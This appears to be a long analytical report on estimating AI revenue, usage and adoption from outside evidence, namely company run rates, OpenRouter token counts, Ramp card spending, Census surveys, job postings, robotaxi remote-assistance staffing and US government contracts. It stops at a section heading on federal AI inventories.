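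The same article estimated first-quarter revenue at $5.25 billion by adding up monthly figures, some of them derived from run rates. This was 11% above the filed figure. Most of the error probably came from March, for which the article used one-twelfth of the $30 billion run rate reported on 6 April. Sales were rising so quickly that a rate measured in early April was too high for March as a whole.

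Used with care, a run rate can show how sales changed within a quarter. Anthropic's $65 billion run rate for July implies sales of about $5.4 billion that month. Subtracting this from the third quarter's $16.96 billion leaves $11.5 billion for August and September, an average of $5.8 billion a month, or $69 billion a year. Most of the growth between the second and third quarters had therefore happened by July, which helps explain why Anthropic's quarterly growth could look strong while its run rate was rising slowly.

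### OpenAI's $70 billion

A run rate also depends on how a company counts sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer can report either $100 of revenue and a $30 expense (gross) or $70 of revenue (net) for the same use of the model. Accounting rules limit which method a company can use in its audited accounts, but they don't cover run rates given to journalists.

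In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this was about $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual method would give, because someone had adjusted the figure to count sales through partners in full. The adjustment made revenue look about 1.4 times as large for the same customers.

Earlier reports gave some reason to doubt the $70 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Forkast, or about $27 billion a year. Willison's summary of the Financial Times story put annualised revenue at just over $40 billion during the third quarter, up 35% since the quarter began. That implies about $30 billion at the end of June, which fits the second-quarter figure well. Reaching $70 billion in September would have required further growth of about 75% within weeks, so a change of definition was a likelier explanation.

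The higher figure may still be better for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts marketplace sales in full and got 48% of its revenue from them in the first half of 2026. FutureSearch had estimated that switching to net figures would cut Anthropic's run rate by 20% to 40%. The upper end looks too high, since a 40% cut would require the cloud companies to keep more than four-fifths of what customers paid them for Claude.

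OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. The $70 billion run rate was 5.4 times that amount, and the $50 billion run rate was 3.8 times. Growth during 2026 explains most of the difference, even for the lower run rate, so the audited figure does not show that either run rate was overstated. Because it measures how much customers paid in 2025, it is a poor guide to how much they were using OpenAI's models by autumn 2026.

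### The workers behind Presto's drive-through orders

Filings can also show how much human labour a supposedly automated product needs, which installation counts don't measure. Presto Automation, an American company, sold restaurants Presto Voice, a speech-recognition system that took drive-through orders. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that, according to Presto's filings, workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

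A worker who corrected one item and a worker who took a whole order would each count as having helped, so the 70% figure doesn't mean people did 70% of the work.

In January 2025 the SEC settled charges against Presto over statements it made between November 2021 and May 2023. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its product removed the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders required human help. Presto also failed to disclose that, until September 2022, every unit in commercial use relied on another company's speech recognition. The SEC ordered Presto not to commit further violations but did not fine it. The workers' role did not appear in filings until about two years after the first misleading statements, and the SEC took another year to act.

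## Traffic, spending and survey measures of AI use

Financial accounts show what customers paid for AI, but not how much they used it. An AI developer's servers log every request, but no regulator makes AI companies publish those logs, whereas California publishes data on robotaxi trips. Outsiders must rely on samples, such as the traffic through one intermediary, the payments of one card company's clients or the answers to a survey. Because each sample covers a different population, the results often disagree.

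### Tokens passing through OpenRouter

Businesses usually build AI into their software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model. Developers meter this use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A short English word is usually one token.

The company OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of models through a single API and publishes token counts for each model. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026, 25 times as many as in the previous twelve months. Weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion at the end of November 2026.

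OpenRouter's figures count actual traffic, but only in a small and unusual part of the market. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put OpenRouter's traffic at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. A company that always uses the same model has little reason to go through an intermediary, so OpenRouter's customers are probably more inclined than most to switch models and look for low prices. OpenRouter says on its *AI Model Rankings* page that its figures don't cover the whole market or developers' own APIs.

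### Web panels and network data

Similarweb, a web-analytics company, estimates website visits and app use. It records the browsing of a panel of people, combines this with data from other sources, and scales the result up to the whole population. Panels like this are useful for ranking large consumer services, but they miss API traffic.

Visits are also hard to convert into users. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Suppose panel data showed 6 billion visits a month to ChatGPT's website (an invented figure), or about 1.4 billion a week. If all 800 million people used the website, they would average 1.7 visits a week. If half of them used only the phone app, the other half would average about 3.5. Both averages are believable, so the panel data would neither confirm nor refute Altman's number.

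Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, offers a free service that looks up the addresses of websites. Its public data site, Cloudflare Radar, uses these lookups to rank online services by popularity. The ranking doesn't show how much more popular one service is than another, and lookups are only loosely related to use. A laptop can store an address and send a hundred prompts after one lookup, while a phone app may trigger lookups in the background when nobody is using it. The data are better for spotting sudden changes, such as an outage or a government blocking a service.

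### Payments by Ramp's customers

Ramp supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, and its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an AI adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product. By that measure, adoption was 55.9% in September 2026. It rose to 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

Payments are better evidence than a company's description of itself, but Ramp's data miss free tools and subscriptions that employees buy for themselves. Its customers also lean towards technology companies, and many large firms manage their spending through competitors such as American Express, as Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. These limits are easily lost when others repeat Ramp's figure, as when FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?*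 (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported it as "more than half of all businesses".

Ramp's figures can also change for reasons unrelated to AI use. In April 2026, 34.4% of its customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). For May, Сизов gives 41% and 39%. Both developers are unlikely to have gained almost seven points in one month. Much of the jump probably comes from a change Ramp made to its method between the two estimates, which it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026).

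Spending in recent months can look too low because some transactions arrive late. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) revised its estimate of July spending by the top 1% of firms from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000, or 8% higher.

### What share of American firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses this question every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share answering yes stayed between 17% and 20%, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

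For late 2025, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives the Census results both as a share of firms and weighted by each firm's number of employees. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* covers November, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals about generative AI for the same month.

| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
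| Firms that say they use AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who say they use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | November 2025 | 45% | Ramp |

Ramp's rate is 2.5 times the Census rate for firms. Its breakdown for September 2026 suggests that adjusting for either company size or sector alone would leave Ramp's rate well above the Census Bureau's. Half of Ramp's small businesses paid for AI, as did 33% of its hotels and restaurants, the lowest share among the sectors it lists.

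The remaining gap probably has two causes. Businesses that choose Ramp's software may be keener on new technology than others of the same size in the same trade. Ramp also argues that surveys miss some adoption, which is plausible because the manager who fills in the form may not know about a subscription on a colleague's card. But Ramp counts a firm as an adopter even if it has only one $20 subscription that hardly anyone uses. The Census figure is the safer estimate of the share of all American firms using AI because the bureau designed its sample to represent them.

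Surveys of large organisations give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Even in the Census data, 50–60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of all firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions.

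A change in a survey's wording can look like growth in AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead of in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Comparing answers from before and after the change would mix new adopters with firms that already used AI, for example in their accounts department.

### Which developer do businesses use most?

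Venture-capital firms run some of the best-known surveys of AI buyers, and they often own shares in the companies they rank. Menlo Ventures, for example, has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that a polling company questioned about 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September for Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its annual report on business AI spending. A month earlier, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about the platforms on which they run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and Marshall (2026) reports the results in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

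| Measure, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms paying the developer, September | 43.8% | 40.6% | – | Ramp |
| Share of token spending, week to 25 September | 51.3% | 44.2% | 1.6% | Ramp |
| Share of API spending, September | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Main agent platform, August | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |

The percentages in the first row are not market shares, because the row counts a firm once for each developer it pays. At least 28.5% of Ramp's customers must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, since only 55.9% paid for any AI. The last row reverses the order of the two developers, but only 162 companies named a main platform, and a company can spend heavily on Claude while running its agents with OpenAI's tools.

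Ramp and Menlo agree on the order of the top two but not on the gap between them. Ramp's token data come only from customers that use its token-management product, and the figures can shift quickly. Four weeks later, Anthropic had 60.5% of spending and OpenAI had 35.1%. OpenAI's token volume grew by about 27% over those weeks, but its share of spending fell, largely because its average price dropped by 42%.

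Surveys by two venture-capital firms, Anthropic's backer Menlo and OpenAI's backer a16z, disagreed more sharply in the previous round. In November 2025 Menlo put Anthropic first, with 40% of spending on language models to OpenAI's 27%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, published by a16z around the same time, gave OpenAI about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes a16z's investment in OpenAI. Each survey favoured the company its sponsor had backed, but that doesn't prove bias, because the samples differed. Menlo surveyed 495 buyers, while a16z polled 100 executives at very large companies, where OpenAI may have been stronger.

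Menlo has also switched from measuring use to measuring spending. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic's share of use at 32% in the middle of that year, and in November Menlo put its share of spending at 40%. The apparent rise therefore reflects both a change in the market and the change in measure.

The measures differ most on Chinese models, which handled 111 trillion (53%) of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Menlo put all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at 19% of American companies' tokens. In Ramp's token data for late October, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 97% and DeepSeek had 0.2%. Ramp may miss Chinese models that its customers rent from American cloud companies, but OpenRouter's ranking clearly does not show what American businesses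 use. The same caution applies to its spending data. On 30 November, OpenRouter's customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), but Google was a distant third in Menlo's data and had about 2% of token spending in Ramp's.

### Why tokens are a poor unit

Developers often announce token totals. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, about five times the rate of OpenAI's API at the time. But Google's total includes automatic features, such as the AI summaries above search results, which appear whether or not the user wants them. Both totals are a poor guide to use today, because they are more than a year old and OpenRouter's weekly traffic has grown 46-fold since then.

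Agents inflate token counts further because the model processes all the earlier text again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens. Over 50 steps, the model processes 1.725 million input tokens, 29 times the 59,000 tokens of text it receives at the last step. On OpenRouter, input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October 2026.

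Developers can store, or cache, text that a model has already read and charge much less for it. OpenRouter's customers pay nearly eight times as much for an ordinary input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token. Customers also pay for the reasoning that models write before they answer, though they mostly don't see it. Tokens also vary in length. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and later models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models did, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

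Whether agents or people appear to use AI more can depend on the unit of measurement. In November 2026, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens and 54% of spending, but only 21% of requests. Menlo used OpenRouter's data to argue that machines doing work had overtaken humans asking questions. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their other spending does, and concluded that people still direct most of that token use.

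Both findings may be right. OpenRouter classifies a customer's access key as an agent based on behaviour such as how often it uses tools and how quickly it sends requests. It says a person could be closely supervising such a key. A programmer who sets an agent to work on Monday morning and stops it on Friday evening would produce the pattern in both datasets.

### Turning revenue into tokens

An analyst who knows a developer's API revenue can estimate its traffic with one division:

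tokens = API revenue / average price per token

Anthropic's sales averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September 2026. If $4 billion of this came from its API (an assumed split), that would correspond to about 5.5 quadrillion tokens a month at $0.73 per million tokens, the average price Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in late September.

The result depends heavily on the price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at $25 per million output tokens.

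| Price per million tokens | Where the price comes from | Tokens a month from $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | List price for Opus 4.8 output, July 2026 | 0.16 quadrillion |
| $1.15 | Ramp's average at its peak, March 2026 | 3.5 quadrillion |
| $0.73 | Ramp's average for Anthropic, late September | 5.5 quadrillion |
| $0.61 | Ramp's average for Anthropic, late October | 6.6 quadrillion |

Dividing spending by the list price for output would make the estimate of tokens used 34 times too low, because most tokens are input, which is cheaper. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, costs $10 per million input tokens, $50 for output and $0.25 for cached text. A request with 90,000 cached tokens, 9,000 new ones and 1,000 of output costs about 16 cents, or $1.63 per million tokens. If only 80,000 tokens were cached and 19,000 were new, the average would rise 60%, to $2.60.

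API revenue is also uncertain. If the API brought in between 50% and 85% of Anthropic's sales, and the average price was between $0.61 and $0.73, the estimate would be 4 to 8 quadrillion tokens a month. Discounts for the largest customers, few of whom use Ramp, would raise the estimate.

Menlo's data allow a rough comparison. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that American businesses used about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month on open-weight models. If that was 19% of the total, they used about 15 quadrillion a month. Dividing the rest among developers by their share of spending gives Anthropic about 7 quadrillion, if it charged the average price for closed models. That is within the range, though Menlo's figure is for American businesses and Anthropic's revenue is worldwide.

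### Comparing the measures with revenue

Menlo estimated that businesses were spending $122.7 billion a year with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in September 2026. By the developers' own numbers, Anthropic's sales were then running at about $69 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $50 billion, so Menlo's total was about 3% higher than their combined $119 billion. The totals are this close partly by luck, because Menlo's includes spending with Google and the developers' includes personal ChatGPT subscriptions. Menlo could also have seen the run rates that both companies had already announced, so its total may not be independent of them.

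Run rates can't show whether Menlo's API shares are right, because they combine API sales with subscriptions. Menlo's shares imply that Anthropic's API revenue was 1.8 times OpenAI's, while its total revenue by run rate was 1.4 times OpenAI's. Both ratios could be correct, since OpenAI earns a lot from ChatGPT subscriptions. The API ratio would be harder to reconcile with total revenue if OpenAI counted cloud sales in full, as Anthropic does, because the two companies' totals would then be about equal.

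Growth rates were not consistently more accurate than levels. Menlo's figures imply that spending with the leading developers grew 7.4-fold, from about $16.5 billion in 2025 to $122.7 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate in August 2025 at $13 billion and Anthropic's at just over $5 billion. Their combined run rate therefore grew about 6.6-fold by September 2026. Menlo's growth estimate was 1.12 times that, slightly less accurate than its estimate of the level. Menlo has also lowered its estimate of total spending in 2025 to $33 billion, from an original $37 billion reported in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026). Using the higher figure would reduce its estimate of total growth from 5.4-fold to 4.8-fold.

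Growth was a better guide than level when comparing Ramp's AI adoption rate with the Census Bureau's. Ramp's rate rose from 45% in November 2025 to just over 50% in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The Census rate rose from 18% to nearly 20% in early May, according to PrincetonInfo's *Census Bureau* (2026). Both rates grew by roughly a tenth, but this one match is weak evidence because the Census rate moves by a point or two anyway.

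Adoption rates are a poor guide to revenue growth. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI barely changed in the year to April 2026, but OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled between August 2025 and August 2026. This can happen because 1% of businesses provide 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kharazian's data. If those firms double their spending, revenue rises sharply but the adoption rate stays the same.

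Ramp's spending data were more accurate, but they understated summer growth. They showed AI spending falling in August, which Ramp attributed to lower prices and engineers' holidays, among other causes. Anthropic's later accounts imply that its average monthly sales in August and September were about 6% above July's. Ramp was therefore right that growth had slowed sharply, but Anthropic's sales had not fallen.

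OpenRouter's growth was the least representative measure. Paid tokens on its platform rose 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, and spending rose 8.4-fold. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose fourfold, from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $119 billion in September. OpenRouter's later end date explains some of the difference, but OpenRouter was also winning customers, so its growth reflects both the market's expansion and its own.

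## Job postings, visa records and staffing

A company has to recruit people well before a product or service launches and generates usage data, so its job postings may show which products it is working on or where it plans to open a service. Staffing records can also show how much human labour an automated service still needs.

### What each record counts

| Record | What it counts | Main weakness |
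|---|---|---|
| Job posting | An advertised role, with its place and duties | One advert can stand for several vacancies or none |
| Professional-network profiles | People who name the company as their employer | Leaves out contractors and people without a profile |
| US work-visa application | Foreign professionals whom an employer proposes to hire or keep | Leaves out citizens, permanent residents and most jobs that need no degree |
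| Company disclosure | Staff in a role that the company defines | Companies choose what to include |

To sponsor someone for an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, an employer must first file an application with the US Department of Labor giving the job title, workplace and pay. The department publishes these applications every quarter. They can reveal a new engineering office, but they don't always lead to new hires, because the worker may not be selected in the visa lottery and employers also file to renew or move existing staff. Few test drivers or remote assistants will appear in the records, because H-1B jobs normally require a degree.

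Job postings disappear quickly. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024), in *Application Flows*, found that adverts on Dice.com, a site for technical jobs, stayed up for a median of seven days. Someone who checks such a site once a month has about a one in four chance of seeing a seven-day advert. Hiring takes much longer. According to HR Dive, an average of 63.5 days passed between a posting and an accepted offer in 2025, and the new employee then has to start work and train.

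### Where Tesla would open next

In August 2025, when Tesla's robotaxis served only Austin and the Bay Area, the company was advertising for vehicle operators in nine places. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Robotaxi service to expand to new cities* (2025) presented these places as the next robotaxi cities. One was Palo Alto, which was already in the Bay Area market. The outcomes for the other eight come from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), and the riders' counts for May described earlier.

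| Place in the adverts | Nearest large city | Robotaxi service by 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Houston | Yes, by May 2026 |
| Farmers Branch | Dallas | Yes, by May 2026 |
| Miami | Miami | Yes, by late July 2026 |
| Tampa | Tampa | Yes, from late July 2026 |
| Clermont | Orlando | Yes, from late July 2026 |
| Brooklyn | New York | No |
| Tempe | Phoenix | No |
| Henderson | Las Vegas | No |

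Five of the eight advertised cities had a service within 15 months. All five are in Texas and Florida, where Kothari notes that Tesla faces fewer regulatory obstacles. Picking the largest cities in those two states, without looking at the adverts, would have worked about as well and would probably also have caught San Antonio, where service began in November even though it was not on the list.

The adverts asked for people to drive an engineering vehicle for long periods and collect audio and camera data "for testing and training purposes", and didn't mention a passenger service. Two news agencies drew different conclusions from one of these listings, in Queens, New York. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Hints at NYC Ride-Hailing With New Autopilot Job Posting* (2025) suggested that Tesla could be looking to expand its ride-hailing to the city. AFP's *Eyeing robotaxis, Tesla hiring New York test car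 operator* (2025), published the same day, described the job as many steps away from a robotaxi service. AFP's more cautious reading has held up so far. There was already a reason to prefer it, because Tesla had not applied for the city or state permits needed even to test with a driver, according to eWeek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Ambitions Hit a New York Roadblock*.

Job postings were a better guide to how Tesla's service would work. In November 2024, about seven months before the Austin launch, *Tesla Seeks Teleoperators to Remotely Drive Cars* (Hope, 2024) described an advert for a software engineer to build remote-control systems for Tesla's robots and planned robotaxis. More such adverts appeared shortly before the launch. InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Hiring Humans To Control Its 'Self-Driving' Robotaxis* linked them to a note by a Morgan Stanley analyst, who had visited Tesla and learned that it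 would rely on "plenty of tele ops". Tesla has since confirmed that it employs remote operators.

Job postings from frontier AI developers need equally close reading. In September 2025 OpenAI sought an engineer for a "paid marketing platform", which some observers took as a sign that ChatGPT would carry adverts. The duties mostly concerned tools for managing and measuring OpenAI's own advertising on other companies' platforms. The posting was therefore poor evidence for the forecast, even though ChatGPT did begin showing adverts to some American users in February 2026.

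### How many postings lead nowhere

Some employers advertise "ghost jobs", which they don't intend to fill soon. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now*, estimated that these make up as many as 21% of adverts. Ng collected about 269,000 English-language interview reviews that job applicants had posted on Glassdoor, then used language models to pick out those suggesting that no real vacancy existed. Ng did not check the vacancies themselves, and the reviews come from people who reached the interview stage, so they would miss an employer that ignored every applicant.

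The recruitment-software company Greenhouse reached a similar figure from different evidence. It reported in 2025 that employers never fill 18–22% of postings in a given quarter, according to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs*. Unfilled postings are not necessarily fake. An article from SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, mentions jobs meant for internal candidates and adverts that recruiters forget to take down.

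Higher estimates of ghost jobs mostly measure other things, such as hires per posting. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) found that American hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. Employers may have filled fewer jobs, or they may have posted more adverts for each job. Ng cites a manufacturer that bought a package of three listings but needed only one hire.

The claim that nearly a third of postings lead to no hire is weaker still. HR Dive traces it to MyPerfectResume, a CV-writing service, which compared 7.4 million US job openings in June 2025 with 5.2 million hires. The official survey behind such figures counts openings at the end of a month but hires throughout it. If employers filled every vacancy in an average of 43 days, the survey would still show 7.4 million openings and 5.2 million hires. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* counts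 any listing more than 30 days old as a potential ghost job, which would include many ordinary vacancies because the average time to an accepted offer is 63.5 days.

The best available estimate is therefore that employers never fill about one in five postings. That rate can't simply be applied to one company, since a hiring freeze would leave all of its postings unfilled. Unfilled postings also matter less than the misreadings described above. Tesla, for example, may well have hired its New York driver and still had no plan to carry passengers there.

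### Measuring AI adoption from hiring

Economists have used the same records to estimate which companies invest in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) introduced an influential method that scores skills instead of relying on a fixed list of AI job titles. In a large set of American job postings, the researchers measured how many of the postings that asked for each skill also asked for one of four core skills: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision. A software tool would score 0.6 if 600 of every 1,000 postings that asked for it also asked for a core skill. A job's score was the average for its skills. The researchers then searched CVs for the most AI-related terms to count the workers with AI skills at each company.

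The CVs improve on postings because they record jobs people took. But both mainly identify companies that build AI systems. A law firm that buys every employee a chatbot subscription but recruits no AI specialists would score close to zero on both measures.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for more direct evidence of use. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. By that test, about 4% of the 285,000 American companies in their data had adopted it by early 2025. In the Census Bureau survey for the following winter, 18% of companies reported using AI. The two samples differ and adoption was growing, but the size of the gap suggests that job postings miss most companies that merely use AI. Postings are better for comparing how much companies invest in AI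 than for counting how many use it.

A job posting is evidence of what a company intends to do, and a CV or headcount is evidence that it is building something, but neither shows that the AI is in use. The number of people on shift to support a running service is better evidence of use, though companies rarely publish it.

### Waymo's remote assistants

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how many people remotely assist their automated vehicles, where those people work and how often they step in. Most disclosed little. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, named two sites and described 12-hour shifts but gave no headcount.

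Waymo gave more detail, telling Markey that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, working from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendors, so counting people who list Waymo as their employer on a professional network could miss them. A specialist team that deals with collisions and the police works only in the United States.

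Waymo gave its fleet at the time as 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Those numbers yield several ratios:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on shift | 3,000 / 70 | 43 |
| Moving vehicles per assistant on shift, assuming 15 miles an hour | 1,590 / 70 | 23 |
| Rides per hour for each assistant on shift | 400,000 / (70 × 168) | 34 |
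| Vehicles per assistant employed, assuming a 40-hour week | 3,000 / 294 | 10 |

People usually quote the first ratio, but many of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment. The last ratio is much lower because keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes at least four people.

These ratios show that people are not secretly driving the cars, since 70 assistants could not steer about 1,600 moving vehicles. Waymo says each assistant answers one request at a time, then returns to a common pool. Even if the assistants never paused, they could have helped for at most about 4% of the time that cars were moving, or 6% if the cars averaged 20 miles an hour.

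The cars may still need their remote assistants. If every ride needed ten seconds of advice, the assistants would be busy for less than a tenth of their shifts, yet no ride could finish without a human. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars ask for help and what happens when nobody answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo called that figure a trade secret, but said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies and that requests per mile have fallen.

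Assistants' advice can still determine what a car does. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at the same time because they were designed to ask for confirmation at junctions where the traffic lights were out. A regulatory filing by Tesla (2026), a competitor, cites Waymo's own statement on the incident to the California utilities commission. Waymo conceded that requests exceeded what its assistants could handle, which led to slow replies, stopped cars and more congestion. It also told the commission that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. A ratio of 43 cars to one assistant may therefore be enough on an ordinary day but leave far too few assistants in an emergency.

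The ratio is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure, but if it still had 70 assistants on duty, each would have covered 57 to 64 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) says Waymo aims to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. A much smaller number would suggest that the cars needed less help, as long as replies had not slowed.

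### Tesla and Cruise

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the same ratio for its robotaxis. In a March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla named remote-assistance centres in Austin and Palo Alto but did not say how many operators work at either. The Palo Alto staff back up the Austin service, so an analyst who saw adverts for remote operators in Palo Alto might wrongly conclude that Tesla was about to remove the drivers from its Bay Area cars.

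Tesla's operators also have more power than Waymo's. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Its nearest equivalent lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla's 2024 advert correctly showed that the company wanted to be able to control cars remotely, but not how rarely it would say it did so.

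If Tesla advertised for operators in bulk, the shift pattern in its letter would help to estimate how many seats the new hires could staff. Operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift, or 37.5 hours in a five-day week, so staffing ten seats around the clock would take about 45 people.

Estimates of Cruise's staffing in 2023 varied widely depending on which workers were counted. In November, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that cars received help 2–4% of the time. The two staffing ratios differ by a factor of 22 to 30, but both could be true, because the newspaper's figure covered a much wider operations staff than the assistants who answered the cars' requests.

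Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant is comparable only with Cruise's 15 to 20, and the improvement could come from better software, busier assistants or a larger fleet that spreads requests more evenly. Waymo told Markey that assistants are a relatively small part of the workforce behind its service, which also includes mechanics, cleaners, depot staff and professional drivers who test the technology. It gave no total, so its equivalent of Cruise's 1.5 workers per vehicle is unknown.

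## Government purchasing records and AI inventories

Government departments have to publish records of much of what they buy. These records can show which AI systems officials have ordered and how much money they have committed, but rarely whether anyone uses the systems. American agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. These are more direct evidence of use, but they depend on what each agency decides to count.

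### From tender to use

A public purchase has five stages, and the public can see less of the later ones:

| Stage | What happens | What the US public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A department describes what it wants and invites offers | The request |
| Award | It chooses a supplier and sets a maximum value | The supplier, the value and a short description |
| Obligation | It legally commits money | The amount, which it can raise later |
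| Payment | It pays the supplier | Totals that are often hard to link to one AI system |
| Use | Staff work with the system | Little beyond inventories and officials' statements |

Classified purchases mostly stay out of these records.

The announced value of a government award can be much larger than the amount obligated. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement for OpenAI to develop AI prototypes for military and administrative work. OpenAI described the $200 million as a ceiling, and the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 at the time. HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal contract data, still shows about $2.0 million obligated in a record last modified in March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. Treating the announced value as money committed would have overstated the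 commitment by a factor of about 100.

Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the OpenAI award with other large Pentagon technology contracts, many of which run for years and guarantee only a small part of the headline sum. By March 2026 the OpenAI agreement looked much like those contracts. The Pentagon may still add money to it, or pay OpenAI through other contracts.

The obligation is also a poor guide to how much the military uses OpenAI's products. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). That was 14 months after the award, and the contract record doesn't show whether the two are connected.

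Searching contracts for an AI developer's name misses systems that an agency gets through another company. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Claude through its contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Contract searches also miss systems that agencies build themselves. Brookings found that agencies had developed 28% of deployed civilian uses entirely in-house, counting only uses whose origin is known.

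### What the federal inventories count

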